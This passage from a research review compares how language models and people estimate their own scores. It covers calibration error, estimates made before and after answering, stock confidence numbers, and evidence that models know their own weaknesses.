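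A low ECE for a count doesn't always mean a good forecast. On college biology, Gemma's answer-free counts averaged 88.6% and its accuracy was 87.1%, so its forecast for the whole set was off by 1.5 points. Its ECE was 14.3 because its counts were too high for some batches and too low for others, and these errors canceled in the total. Llama 3 8B's forecast for the same set was worse, at 80% against an accuracy of 73.6%, but its ECE was only 6.4, the same as the error in the average. A model that gives the same count for every batch gets this result, because all its batches fall into one bin and the differences in their accuracy average out.

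Llama 3.2 90B had the lowest ECE in the appendix, 1.0 point, for its answer-free counts on high-school biology. Its estimated accuracy was 80.6% and its actual accuracy was 80.3%. The close match was a coincidence, because the model estimated about 80% for nearly every set and its score here was unusually low. It got 92% or 93% right on the same set in the other two conditions.

Anyone forecasting a total should therefore look at signed errors and also test the method on easy questions. Stronger models would find most of Xu and colleagues' questions easy, and an answer-free count could make the forecast worse on easy questions.

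### Item confidence without an answer

Filling the empty cell in the table of averages would show whether dropping the answers helps by itself. If it does, the model's confidence in single questions should also be more accurate when it has not answered them.

As explained earlier, ratings given before and after answering have different targets but should have the same average over many questions. *CALIBER* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to give both, treats them as probabilities based on different information. Each can be perfectly calibrated. A model with less information should be less able to tell right answers from wrong ones, but this alone should not raise its ECE.

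Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, collected both ratings from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model first estimated its chance of solving a question, with instructions not to try solving it. It then answered with step-by-step reasoning. Finally, it saw the question and its answer again and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. There were 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. The table gives the ECE in points.

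| Model and questions | Before answering | After answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 19.5 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 38.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 48.3 | 28.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 34.1 | 47.2 |

Estimating before answering made the error larger in three cases, hardly changed it for trivia, and made it smaller only for Claude on logic puzzles. The error was also larger before answering on another 201 questions, asked in Marathi, about local news in the Indian state of Maharashtra. It was 42.1 points before answering and 28.7 after for GPT-5.4, and 37.8 before and 25.5 after for Claude.

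The exception for Claude is doubtful. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) reports results for the same two models, but gives Claude's error on logic after answering as 27 points instead of 47. If 27 is right, answering improved Claude's confidence on logic too. The two papers describe different collections of questions, but ten of the twelve ECE values for these models agree after rounding, as do all twelve values for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The papers therefore seem to report largely the same data, and at least some of the figures or descriptions are probably wrong.

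The second paper adds five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Across three subject areas, their ECE was larger before answering than after in 14 of 15 cases and equal in the other. It averaged about 35 points before answering and 30 after. These levels are not typical of ordinary use, because Kale selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. A model that normally gets 90% right would look far more overconfident on such a set. But both ratings used the same questions, so the selection doesn't obviously favor either.

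The limit on reply length in *Beyond Calibration* may have favored the rating made after answering. Kale capped replies at 450 tokens, or roughly 340 words, which could cut off the reasoning on a hard problem before the model reached an answer. Only the later rating could take this into account, because the unfinished answer was available by then.

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters to rate their confidence with and without an answer, on trivia and on MMLU, the source of Xu and colleagues' easier questions. These small models were also all systematically overconfident on both tests, with or without an answer. On MMLU, neither rating separated right answers from wrong ones well. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.49 to 0.54 without an answer and from 0.50 to 0.63 with one.

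Dropping the answer therefore doesn't reliably improve confidence estimates for single questions, and in Kale's data it usually made them worse. Yet it lowered the average error of the count estimates in all three of Xu and colleagues' main models. Perhaps it helps only when a model judges a whole batch, but other differences between the experiments could explain the mixed results.

One difference is how much the model learned by answering. Kale's models wrote out their reasoning, which could reveal that a problem was harder than it looked. In a sample of 200 wrong answers, confidence was generally lower after answering than before. For answers that contained invented facts, it fell from 84% to 76%. Choosing a letter reveals much less, so a coherent model should estimate almost the same number of correct answers before and after choosing. Gemma's estimate was 12 points higher after it answered,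 although its accuracy was the same.

The experiments also differed in where the answers appeared. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote its answers and its estimate in the same reply, while Kale inserted the answer into a new prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. If the same happens with counts, Xu and colleagues' models may have given high estimates because their own answers were in the same reply. A count requested in a new prompt, with the answers pasted in, would then be lower.

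The models also come from different years, and none of these studies collected item confidence without answers on the question sets that Xu and colleagues used. Their experiment could easily be extended to do this. A model would rate its chance of getting each question right without answering it, and its average rating for a batch could be compared with its answer-free count estimate for the same batch. Neither forecast would involve an answer, so any consistent difference between them would be a true confidence-frequency gap.

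## Whether answering the questions improves a model's count estimate

Xu and colleagues found that models usually gave higher counts after answering the questions than without answering them, but the models could see the questions both times. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked for the first estimate before showing the questions. They also gave the same tasks to people, so their results show whether humans and chatbots revise estimates of their own scores in the same way.

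The researchers ran five studies between November 2023 and March 2025, typing the prompts by hand into free public chatbots. In every study, participants picked an answer to each question, rated their confidence in it, and at the end estimated how many of their answers were right. In the last three studies, they also gave an estimate at the start. This came after a practice round of three or five questions, for which they learned the right answers, but before they saw any question that would count. The early estimate is therefore a blind count estimate made after a little feedback, and the later one is an after-the-fact count estimate made without feedback on the main questions.

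The first two studies were about future events. In one, 502 people each predicted a week of American football games. They got 60.6% right and estimated 58.7%. ChatGPT-3.5 got 66.4% right and estimated 67.1%, while Google's Bard got 56.7% right and estimated 65.7%. Each chatbot made its predictions once a week, so these averages come from only nine estimates by ChatGPT and ten by Bard. ChatGPT's average estimate was within one point of its average score, but its weekly estimates missed by 9.4 points on average. The estimates stayed close to 67%, while its score varied from week to week about as much as luck would produce with 12 to 16 games a week.

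In the other study, 106 people predicted the winners of nine Oscars, with five nominees for each. They got 41% right and estimated 48%. ChatGPT-3.5 got 58% right and estimated 65%, while Gemini 1.0 Ultra's score and estimate both averaged 68%. Each chatbot did the task 15 times for the same ceremony, so one surprise winner would have lowered the score of every run that picked the favorite.

### Estimates before and after the task

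In the third study, a drawing game, participants guessed what 20 quick sketches depicted. The fourth used 22 trivia questions that are hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. The fifth used 30 questions about an unnamed American university, such as whether the women's basketball team had better grades than the men's. Both quizzes offered two options per question. The university quiz had three rounds of ten questions with separate estimates for each round, which this report adds together.

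The drawing game had 164 human players and 30 runs of each chatbot. Each quiz had 110 people and 100 runs of each chatbot. The table gives average scores and estimates as percentages of the questions, and the change in percentage points.

| Task | Judge | Correct | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | People | 61.9 | 65.5 | 64.4 | −1 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 62.5 | 66.2 | 80.4 | +14 |
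| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.7 | 50.2 | 72.0 | +22 |
| Trivia | People | 52.4 | 50.7 | 44.0 | −7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 62.8 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 0 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.6 | 67.1 | 74.9 | +8 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 73.5 | 64.1 | 68.5 | +4 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 59.8 | 67.1 | 62.2 | −5 |
| University | People | 51.5 | 59.9 | 55.7 | −4 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 54.3 | 75.6 | 76.4 | +1 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.6 | 59.2 | 67.5 | +8 |
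| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64.3 | 63.1 | 67.5 | +4 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 58.3 | −2 |

On the drawings, Gemini predicted that it would recognize 10.03 of the 20, recognized 0.93, and then estimated that it had recognized 14.40. ChatGPT-4 predicted 13.23, recognized 12.50, and afterwards estimated 16.07. Feedback from the practice round should have lowered Gemini's estimates. If the five practice drawings were as hard as the rest, Gemini would have got all five wrong in about four runs out of five.

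People's estimates fell in all three tasks. The chatbots' estimates rose in eight of ten cases, and both exceptions were Haiku's. Cash and colleagues focus instead on the average absolute error of the estimates. People's error shrank from 2.95 to 2.36 drawings in the drawing game and marginally on the university quiz, but did not change significantly on the trivia quiz. Gemini's error grew in all three tasks. ChatGPT's grew greatly in the drawing game and slightly on the university quiz, while Haiku's shrank on both quizzes. The researchers conclude that people generally learn from doing a task and that chatbots, apart from Haiku, often do not.

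Much of this pattern follows from the direction of the change, since raising an estimate reduces its error only if it was too low. Sonnet's average estimate rose by about four points on both quizzes. This helped on the trivia, where it had started nine points too low, but on the university quiz it had started only one point too low, so the rise made it too high. A smaller error after the task therefore doesn't by itself show that a judge learned something from doing it.

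People's estimates also improved less consistently than the researchers' public accounts suggest. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's announcement of the study, Bittel quotes Cash's example of people who expect 18 right answers, get 15, and afterwards estimate about 16. People's estimates did move toward their true score on the drawings and the university quiz, but on the trivia their average estimate fell from 11.15, close to the true score of 11.52, to 9.69. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, an earlier poster by Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, reports that the fall in people's average overconfidence on the drawings was not statistically significant.

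The chatbot results are less firm than the number of runs suggests. As Cash and colleagues acknowledge, a hundred runs of one model on the same 22 questions are not like a hundred people, because the model tends to give similar answers each time. More runs make the average for those 22 questions more precise, but they don't show what would happen with another set. A coherent judge may raise its estimate on one batch that turns out easier than expected, so it would take many batches to show that a model raises its estimates predictably. Still, in seven of the eight cases where the estimate rose, the first estimate was already too high or the increase took it past the true score, so finding the questions easier than expected is a weak justification for raising it.

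Not all newer models overestimate their accuracy before answering. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, showed models two examples of a kind of question about images, then asked what percentage of 100 unseen questions of that kind they would answer correctly. Averaged over 11 kinds of questions, 26 open models predicted 84% and got 72%. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% and got 87%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted 12 and 18 points less than they achieved. If answering the questions raised these last two models' estimates as it raised Sonnet's on the trivia, the estimates would become more accurate even if the models hadn't noticed how well they were doing.

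### Whether the estimates follow the scores

Someone who learns from doing a task should give a higher estimate when it has gone well than when it has gone badly. Cash and colleagues don't report how closely estimates and scores moved together, but their published statistics are enough to calculate it from the identity

Var(estimate − score) = Var(estimate) + Var(score) − 2 Cov(estimate, score)

They give the standard deviations of the estimates and the scores, and their t statistics imply the standard deviation of the difference. These three standard deviations determine the covariance, and dividing it by the product of the first two gives the correlation.

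Among people playing the drawing game, the correlation between estimate and score rose from about 0.3 before the game to nearly 0.4 after it. The practice drawings gave them some basis for the first estimate, because they came from the same artist as the rest. ChatGPT-4's correlation was about 0.3 before the game and 0.2 or lower afterwards, but these figures are rough because there were only 30 runs.

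On the quizzes, the correlation between people's estimates and their scores was close to zero or slightly negative, both before and after answering. They got barely half of the two-choice questions right, and their scores varied no more than if everyone had tossed a coin, so there was little difference in ability to detect. By answering the questions, people could have learned that they were guessing, which would justify an estimate of 11 on the trivia, but not whose guesses were lucky.

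The four chatbots' correlations on the quizzes were also within about 0.2 of zero, both before and after they answered the questions. Chance may explain these low correlations too, because when a model answers the same questions a hundred times, its results vary mainly on the questions where it is unsure. Chance is less likely to explain the average estimates. ChatGPT-4o got 63% right on the trivia and 54% on the university questions, but all four of its average estimates were between 75% and 79%. Answering the questions did not help it distinguish the easier quiz from the harder one.

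### The missing feeling of difficulty

Cash and colleagues explain this by saying that people can feel how hard a task is and language models presumably cannot. They draw on the psychologist Koriat's scheme, which sorts the cues people use to judge their own performance into three kinds. *Intrinsic* cues belong to the task itself, such as how hard a type of word is to memorize. *Extrinsic* cues belong to the circumstances, such as whether the word came last in a list. *Mnemonic* cues come from the experience of doing the task, such as how easily an answer came to mind.

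A chatbot can learn from its training text which questions tend to be hard, which gives it intrinsic cues. But on this account, it has no experience of effort that it could use to correct its first estimate. In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast interview, Oppenheimer describes how a human player might remember having no idea about one drawing and finding another very simple, and revise their estimate accordingly.

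This explains why a model's estimate might fail to improve. A model that has learned nothing from answering should repeat its first estimate, as ChatGPT-4o nearly did on both quizzes. But the account doesn't explain why Gemini's estimate rose by 22 points on the drawings and eight on each quiz, or why Haiku's estimates were lower. Cash and colleagues say that Haiku merits further study.

The chatbots' confidence in single answers also separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. On the drawings, it did so almost as well as people's confidence, with an AUROC of 0.76 for ChatGPT-4, 0.74 for Gemini and 0.79 for people. On the trivia, people (0.50) and Haiku (0.48) were at chance, but ChatGPT-4o reached 0.57, Gemini 0.62 and Sonnet 0.65. On the university questions, people and chatbots all scored between 0.52 and 0.58.

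These ratings could come entirely from intrinsic cues, such as how obscure a question looked, so they don't refute the claim that models feel no difficulty. But these cues should have been enough to improve the second estimate, because the model made the first before seeing any questions and the second after seeing them all. If it could tell which questions looked hard, it could have lowered its estimate.

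Models in *Beyond Confidence* also rated how much effort a task involved, and these ratings predicted correctness slightly better than confidence did (an average AUROC of 0.682 against 0.664). Effort was the better predictor for tasks that required knowledge of a procedure (0.769 against 0.681), but it was much worse for factual knowledge, which quizzes mostly test (0.683 against 0.825). An effort rating may be a judgment about the type of task, so it is not evidence that the model experienced anything.

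Kim and Moon found better evidence that answering produces new information. They measured where each model did better or worse than expected from other models' performance, and checked which signals correlated with this pattern. Predictions the models made before answering correlated with it at only 0.12 on average. The models then answered five questions of each kind, without learning whether they were right. The probabilities they assigned to the words of their answers correlated with the pattern at 0.26, but the confidence they stated right after each answer correlated at only 0.13.

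So a modest signal about the model's own weaknesses appeared while it was answering, but its stated confidence hardly reflected that signal. This suggests a variation on Cash and colleagues' explanation, in which models have something that could serve as a mnemonic cue but do not use it when asked for a number. Kim and Moon did not test whether the signal would improve an estimate of how many of those same answers were right.

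When models do use their past results, they seem to read them as an outsider would. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. When they were given a record of their own measured behavior, their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with the truth. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the other models' behavior from the same records, with a correlation of 0.28. If those models had remembered what their work was like, they should have predicted their own behavior better than Sonnet did.

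### The effect of seeing finished answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models have extra confidence in their own answers. This may be why most of the chatbots' estimates rose, since all their answers were in the conversation by the time of the second estimate. It would not explain Haiku's estimate, and the effect would have to be large for ChatGPT-4 on the drawings but nearly absent for ChatGPT-4o on the quizzes.

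Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared models' estimates before and after work on 100 programming tasks. Each model estimated the chance that a copy of itself would solve, or had solved, each task. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 were more overconfident when they could see the finished code. Gemini 3 Pro was less overconfident when it could see the code. Its average estimate fell from 99% to 77%, still well above its copy's 22% success rate.

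For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than later ones, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing plausible code leads the model to give less weight to the task's difficulty. A model's preference for its own work does not seem necessary to explain the result. GPT rated its own code 23 points higher than code by another company's model, but Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own.

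Seeing work in progress instead lowered Claude's estimates. They averaged 58% when the copy was a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters. The average fell by 46 points on tasks the copy went on to solve and by 38 on tasks it failed. Like the chatbots' rising counts, this large drop had little to do with how well the work was going.

Another experiment by Kim and Moon comes closer to isolating the effect of a model seeing its own answers. They again asked the model for a prediction about 100 new questions, but added a record of questions of the same kind that it had answered earlier. The table gives the 26 open models' average prediction error in percentage points.

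| Earlier answers in the record | Without marks | Marked right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.8 | 20.6 |
| 5 | 20.4 | 15.5 |
| 15 | 18.8 | 12.3 |

With no record of earlier answers, the error was 22.0 points. Most of the models had overestimated themselves, so the error should have grown if seeing their answers made them more optimistic. It grew slightly with two unmarked answers and shrank with five or fifteen, which is evidence against the idea that unmarked answers always raise an estimate. But the models were predicting their results on new questions, and they saw their old answers as a record in the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues would expect the effect to be strongest when the answers appear as the model's own earlier replies.

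The marks helped much more than the answers did, but the models did not use them fully. Repeating the share of right answers in a record of 15 would have given an error of 8.7 points. When Kim and Moon replaced the record with one line stating how many answers had been right, the models' error was 11.8 points, and 89% of the predictions that differed from the stated share were higher than it.

These results suggest another reason why the chatbots' second estimates were often worse. The chatbots gave their first estimate right after seeing their practice answers marked, but by the second they had given 20 or more unmarked answers (ten in each round of the university quiz), and the practice results were much further back in the conversation. The first estimate may have been better because it followed feedback, rather than because it came before the unmarked questions. Asking for the first estimate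 without a practice round would test this.

### The confidence-frequency gap in the same studies

Cash and colleagues collected the data needed to calculate the confidence-frequency gap for people and chatbots on the same questions. They use confidence on each question to measure how well it separates right answers from wrong ones and to compare people with chatbots question by question, but they don't compare average confidence with the count estimate. The supplement lists mean confidence on each question for the last three studies. Averaging those figures for each judge and subtracting the count estimate made after answering would give the gap.

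The article alone shows that people had a positive gap on the trivia. Their confidence scale started at 50%, so their averaged confidence was at least six points above their count estimate of 44%. The scale did not create this inconsistency by hiding lower confidences, because anyone who thinks their answer to a two-choice question has less than a 50% chance of being right should choose the other one. People who leave some of their lucky guesses out of the count would be expected to give an estimate below half.

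The chatbots' count estimates on the quizzes were all above 50%, so the 50% minimum on the confidence scale doesn't determine whether the gap is positive or negative. The drawing game would give the clearest comparison, because its confidence scale ran from 0 to 100%. The football predictions used the same 50–100% scale as the quizzes, and the Oscar predictions used a scale from 20 to 100%.

The averages would also help explain why the chatbots' estimates changed. By the time a chatbot gave its second estimate, the conversation contained its confidence in every answer, and it could have worked out a total from those numbers. If it did, its second estimate should be close to its average confidence, and Haiku's estimates would have fallen because its confidences averaged less than its first estimate. For Gemini on the drawings, the average would have to be about 72%. If it was much lower, it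 was a better forecast than Gemini's second estimate.

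## What a model's count estimate could be based on

A language model that has just rated its confidence in 20 answers could add up those ratings and report the total as its estimated score. It could also ignore them and recall how language models, or people, usually do on that sort of quiz. Or it could give a number that sounds reasonable for any quiz, such as 15 out of 20. All three processes can produce the same number, so a single estimate doesn't show which one the model used. But changing the task should affect the estimate differently depending on the process.

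### What each process predicts

The table lists predictions for a count estimate expressed as a percentage. The last column shows whether anyone seems to have tested each prediction on models' counts.

| Change to the task | Adding up impressions | Recalling usual scores | Stock number | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder questions under the same label | Falls | Hardly changes | Doesn't change | Partly |
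| Same questions, test named instead of disguised | Doesn't change | Moves toward the test's known scores | Doesn't change | No |
| Batches of 2 instead of 50 | Varies much more between batches | Same for every batch | Same for every batch | Only 10 against 5 |
| Item confidences visible in the conversation | Moves toward their average | Doesn't change | Doesn't change | No |

All three processes can give the same average, so the prediction about short batches concerns how much the estimates vary. The mean difficulty of two randomly drawn questions varies five times as much as that of 50. If a model's estimate adds up its impressions of each question, it should therefore be 2 for some pairs and 0 for others. A stock answer of 75% would come to one and a half questions, so the estimate would have to be rounded to 1 or 2, and it would be the same for every pair. In people, the gap between the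 two kinds of estimate shrank in short batches, apparently because they could remember how sure they had been of each answer. If models' counts also miss some impressions in a long list, they should rise as a share of the batch as batches get shorter.

Xu and colleagues come closest to testing the first prediction, because their count prompts showed ten questions without naming the test. Most of their models gave lower counts for expert questions, so those models were not using a single stock number. Llama 3.2 90B behaved as if it had one, estimating 80% on most sets regardless of difficulty. But the lower counts fit both of the other processes, since a model can recognize expert-level questions and base its estimate on the low scores typical of such tests. Separating the two processes would require hard and easy questions that look alike, such as questions from the same chapter of the same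 test, with difficulty measured by how many other models answered correctly.

GPT-4o's counts rose in the same researchers' comparison of batches of ten and five, but they published only averages, which can't show how the model produced its counts. The chatbots in the previous section could see their own confidence ratings when they estimated their scores, but no comparison group made estimates without seeing them, so we can't tell whether the ratings affected the estimates.

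A model might also combine the processes, for example by starting from a usual score and lowering it if the questions look hard. When it estimates its score before seeing any questions, it has nothing to add up, so the estimate must come from one of the other two processes or from feedback on earlier questions.

### Stock numbers

There is good evidence that models give stock confidence ratings on single questions. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100%. On average, 91.7% of the readable ratings were 95% or higher, although the models got only 59% to 76% of the questions right. Two models never gave a rating below 50%.

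Larger models sometimes do this too. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters, for a number from 0 to 100 on a hard multiple-choice test, more than 98% of its answers were 100. All four models tested in that part of the study got fewer than half of the questions right.

The stock number is not always high. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model as an agent carrying out multi-step tasks in a simulated household. Before each of 64 tasks, the untrained model gave its chance of success as exactly 50%. It succeeded at about 20% of tasks in the main test.

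These results concern single questions and tasks, so they don't show that counts are stock numbers too. But they make it harder to tell whether a model is adding up its ratings or giving a stock number. If a model rates every answer at 95%, adding up its ratings for 20 questions gives 19 out of 20, and so does a stock answer of 95%. Making the ratings visible would not change such a model's count.

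Good calibration wouldn't show how the model arrived at its estimate either. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) points out that a model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. A model that gets 75% of questions right and gives 75% as its confidence in each answer would be perfectly calibrated without assessing any individual question.

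### Recalling how tests usually go

A model can base its estimate on usual scores only if it has some idea of what they are. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They described each test, including its subject, answer format and scoring method, but left out its name and any scores. They then asked other models to predict the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

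GPT-5's predictions missed by 14.7 points on average for results from 2023 and 2024, compared with 21.4 points for always guessing the average result. For results from 2025, GPT-5 missed by 14.8 points, and guessing the average missed by 23.0. GPT-5 did about as well on 79 results from newly released papers, missing by 15.0 points compared with 25.5 for guessing the average, so its accuracy did not come only from published numbers in its training data. Seven doctoral students in the field made 140 predictions and missed by 19.6 points on average, hardly better than the 21.7 points for guessing the average.

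To see what influenced the predictions, Park and colleagues took 50 descriptions and changed only the number of answer options, from 2 up to 20. In all 50 cases, the predicted score fell as options were added, by 15.6 points on average. If that is the fall from 2 options to 20, it is about what you would expect for a model that knows 65% of the answers and guesses the rest, whose expected score would fall from 82.5% to 66.75%. People who forget to count their lucky guesses would give the same estimate for any number of options. GPT-5 seems to allow for guessing, at least when it predicts another model's score.

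Forecasting from a description is therefore possible, although an error of 15 points is as large as the usual human gap. However, GPT-5 was predicting other models' scores, and Park and colleagues didn't compare named with disguised tests. Predicting its own score poses another difficulty for a model, because its training text mostly describes its predecessors. If it relies on their scores and has improved on them, its blind counts should be too low. Two recent models in the previous section did underestimate themselves, by 12 and 18 points, but they had also seen two example questions, so other explanations are possible.

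More recent models can make more specific forecasts. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 ideas that models had proposed for improving machine-learning systems. They asked models to predict the effect of each idea before anyone ran the experiment. Predictions from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variance in the results. The researchers found no evidence that models favored their own ideas.

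### Forecasts of success on programming tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model's average estimate was higher than the share of tasks it solved. Newer Claude models overestimated themselves less than older ones, but OpenAI's and Meta's models showed no such trend.

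In a second experiment, the models received nine job offers in a row. A model that accepted a job earned a dollar for solving the task and lost a dollar for failing. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. Everything that had happened so far stayed in the conversation. On the ninth offer, every model's average estimate was still above 50%.

Some models changed their behavior much more than their estimates. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the jobs, which is the ideal rate, but its stated chance of success had fallen much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. Another possible explanation is that the stated number is close to a stock answer, while the decision uses more of what the model has learned from its failures. Asking the model how many of the next ten jobs it could complete would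 help distinguish these explanations.

Models can also share a wrong impression of a task. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before any work began, whether the attempt at each programming task would succeed. The three models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. As in Barkan and colleagues' experiments, the models judged one task at a time. None of these studies asked a model how many tasks in a batch it would complete.

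### Knowing the questions or knowing oneself

A model that adds up its impressions of the questions may be judging how hard they are for anyone, or how hard they are for itself. Moran and Whiting (2026) tried to separate the two in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They asked 20 models to say yes or no to whether they could answer each question on six tests covering facts, law, mathematics and programming, and compared the replies with the models' results.

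For each test, they also picked one or two typical models and asked them about every question 20 times. They then compared how well two measures predicted whether the model would get a question right: how often the model itself said yes, and the share of all 20 models that said yes when asked once. The share across models had the higher AUROC in six of seven comparisons and was practically tied in the seventh. Its average AUROC was 0.68, against 0.62 for the model's own judgments.

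This suggests that the replies mostly reflect general difficulty, but the comparison favors the consensus. Errors that differ between models partly cancel in a vote across 20 models, whereas asking one model 20 times repeats its errors. The consensus could therefore do better even if each model's replies contained some information specific to that model.

Moran and Whiting's other test avoids this problem by comparing pairs of models on questions where one replied that it could answer and the other replied that it couldn't. If these replies reflect each model's own strengths, the model that replied yes should do better on those questions. The correlation between replying yes and doing better was only 0.04 on the factual test and 0.07 on the main mathematics test, and in most cases it disappeared when the two models were about equally accurate overall. The exception was the mathematics test,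 where some models had solved the problem before giving their yes or no. However, yes-or-no replies are a coarse measure because they don't distinguish 60% confidence from 90%.

A model's count depends more on its overall tendency to say yes than on how it ranks the questions. Models that said yes unusually often on one test tended to do so on others (the typical correlation was about 0.5), but the share of yes replies was a poor guide to a model's accuracy. So when a model counts the questions it thinks it can answer, it may use widely shared knowledge to rank them, but the total may depend largely on its own habit of saying yes.

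Two other studies find that models have much in common. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) compared 33 models and found a reliable shared pattern in the subjects where their confidence best separates right answers from wrong ones, but the differences between individual models were too unreliable to interpret. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained a Llama model and a Qwen model to predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly. Without being given Llama's answer, each predicted correctly roughly 78% of the time.

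That tie is weaker evidence than it seems, because Llama gets 78.3% of these questions right, so always predicting success would be about as accurate. A later experiment in the same paper is more convincing. The researchers trained one small model on the records of eight models and compared it with eight predictors, each trained on one model's record. The model trained on all the records was more accurate for each of the eight models, by 2.2 points on average, so other models' mistakes evidently help to predict a model's own.

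When models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, the general difficulty of the questions may be enough for a good estimate of how many a model will get right. Information about the model's own abilities would improve the estimate most where the model is unusually strong or weak, and where typical scores would therefore be misleading.

### The case for self-knowledge

The best evidence for self-knowledge comes from models' internal activity. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, recorded this activity in three models as they read questions, then trained simple classifiers on it to predict whether a particular model would answer correctly. On the full sets of questions, a model's own activity generally predicted its success no better than another model's did. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics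 problems, so signs of one model's success also predicted the other's.

The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity now predicted its success better than the other model's activity did in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. In mathematics, it had no advantage. Choosing these questions puts predictions from the other model's activity at a disadvantage, because any sign that the other model will succeed is a sign that the first will fail. But this disadvantage can arise only if a model's activity contains information specific to that model.

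*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) adds that something like a confidence signal forms while a model is answering, before any request for a rating. After a batch, a model could therefore have a signal for each answer and base its count on all of them. No study seems to have checked whether models do this.

Training can make models use information about themselves. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the models' stated estimates correlated only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics not covered in training. Some of the improvement may come from a change in how the estimates were measured, because the researchers read the trained estimates from the models' internal activity instead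 of asking for a number.

The models' trained estimates followed accuracy on questions similar to their training questions, but on other subjects they followed *output consistency*, which is high when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option. Consistency and accuracy are usually high together, but a model can also be consistent by always picking the same wrong answer. For one model tested on medical questions, the trained estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy.

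Consistency is information about the model itself, and it carried over to new subjects. But if a quiz is full of questions that mislead the model in the same way every time, adding up estimates based on consistency would give far too high a total. People's confidence fails on misleading questions for a similar reason. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that one theory of human confidence also bases it on how consistently the same answer comes to mind.

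Models also seem to act on their confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions, and it got 63.7% right. When they added a fifth option that let it decline to answer, it declined 56.6% of the questions. Its first-round confidence, measured from its option probabilities, was a much better predictor of whether it declined than the question's difficulty was.

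They then changed the internal activity of Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion parameters. They first averaged its activity over 25 questions where it strongly preferred giving an answer to declining, and over 25 where the preference was weak. They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activity on 500 new questions, or subtracted it. Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions when they pushed it toward low confidence and 7.0% when they pushed it toward high confidence.

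It is less certain that this pattern represents confidence. The researchers defined it by comparing answering with declining, so it may partly represent the tendency to decline. Adding it would then change how often Gemma declines, whatever its confidence. Even if Gemma does act on its confidence, that confidence may be inaccurate. Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right when it answered a third of the questions and 53.7% when it answered 93%, so the extra questions it answered were only slightly harder for it. Researchers could extend the experiment to counts by adding the same pattern while Gemma estimates its score on a batch. If the estimate rose and fell with the pattern, it could not be a stock number or a remembered score.

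In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues asked models how many of ten questions "A", a person with a given role, could answer. The same prompt could test self-knowledge if A were another language model whose real score differed from that of the model being asked. A model with self-knowledge should then give a higher count for whichever of the two scores higher.

### "Out of 100 questions like this one"

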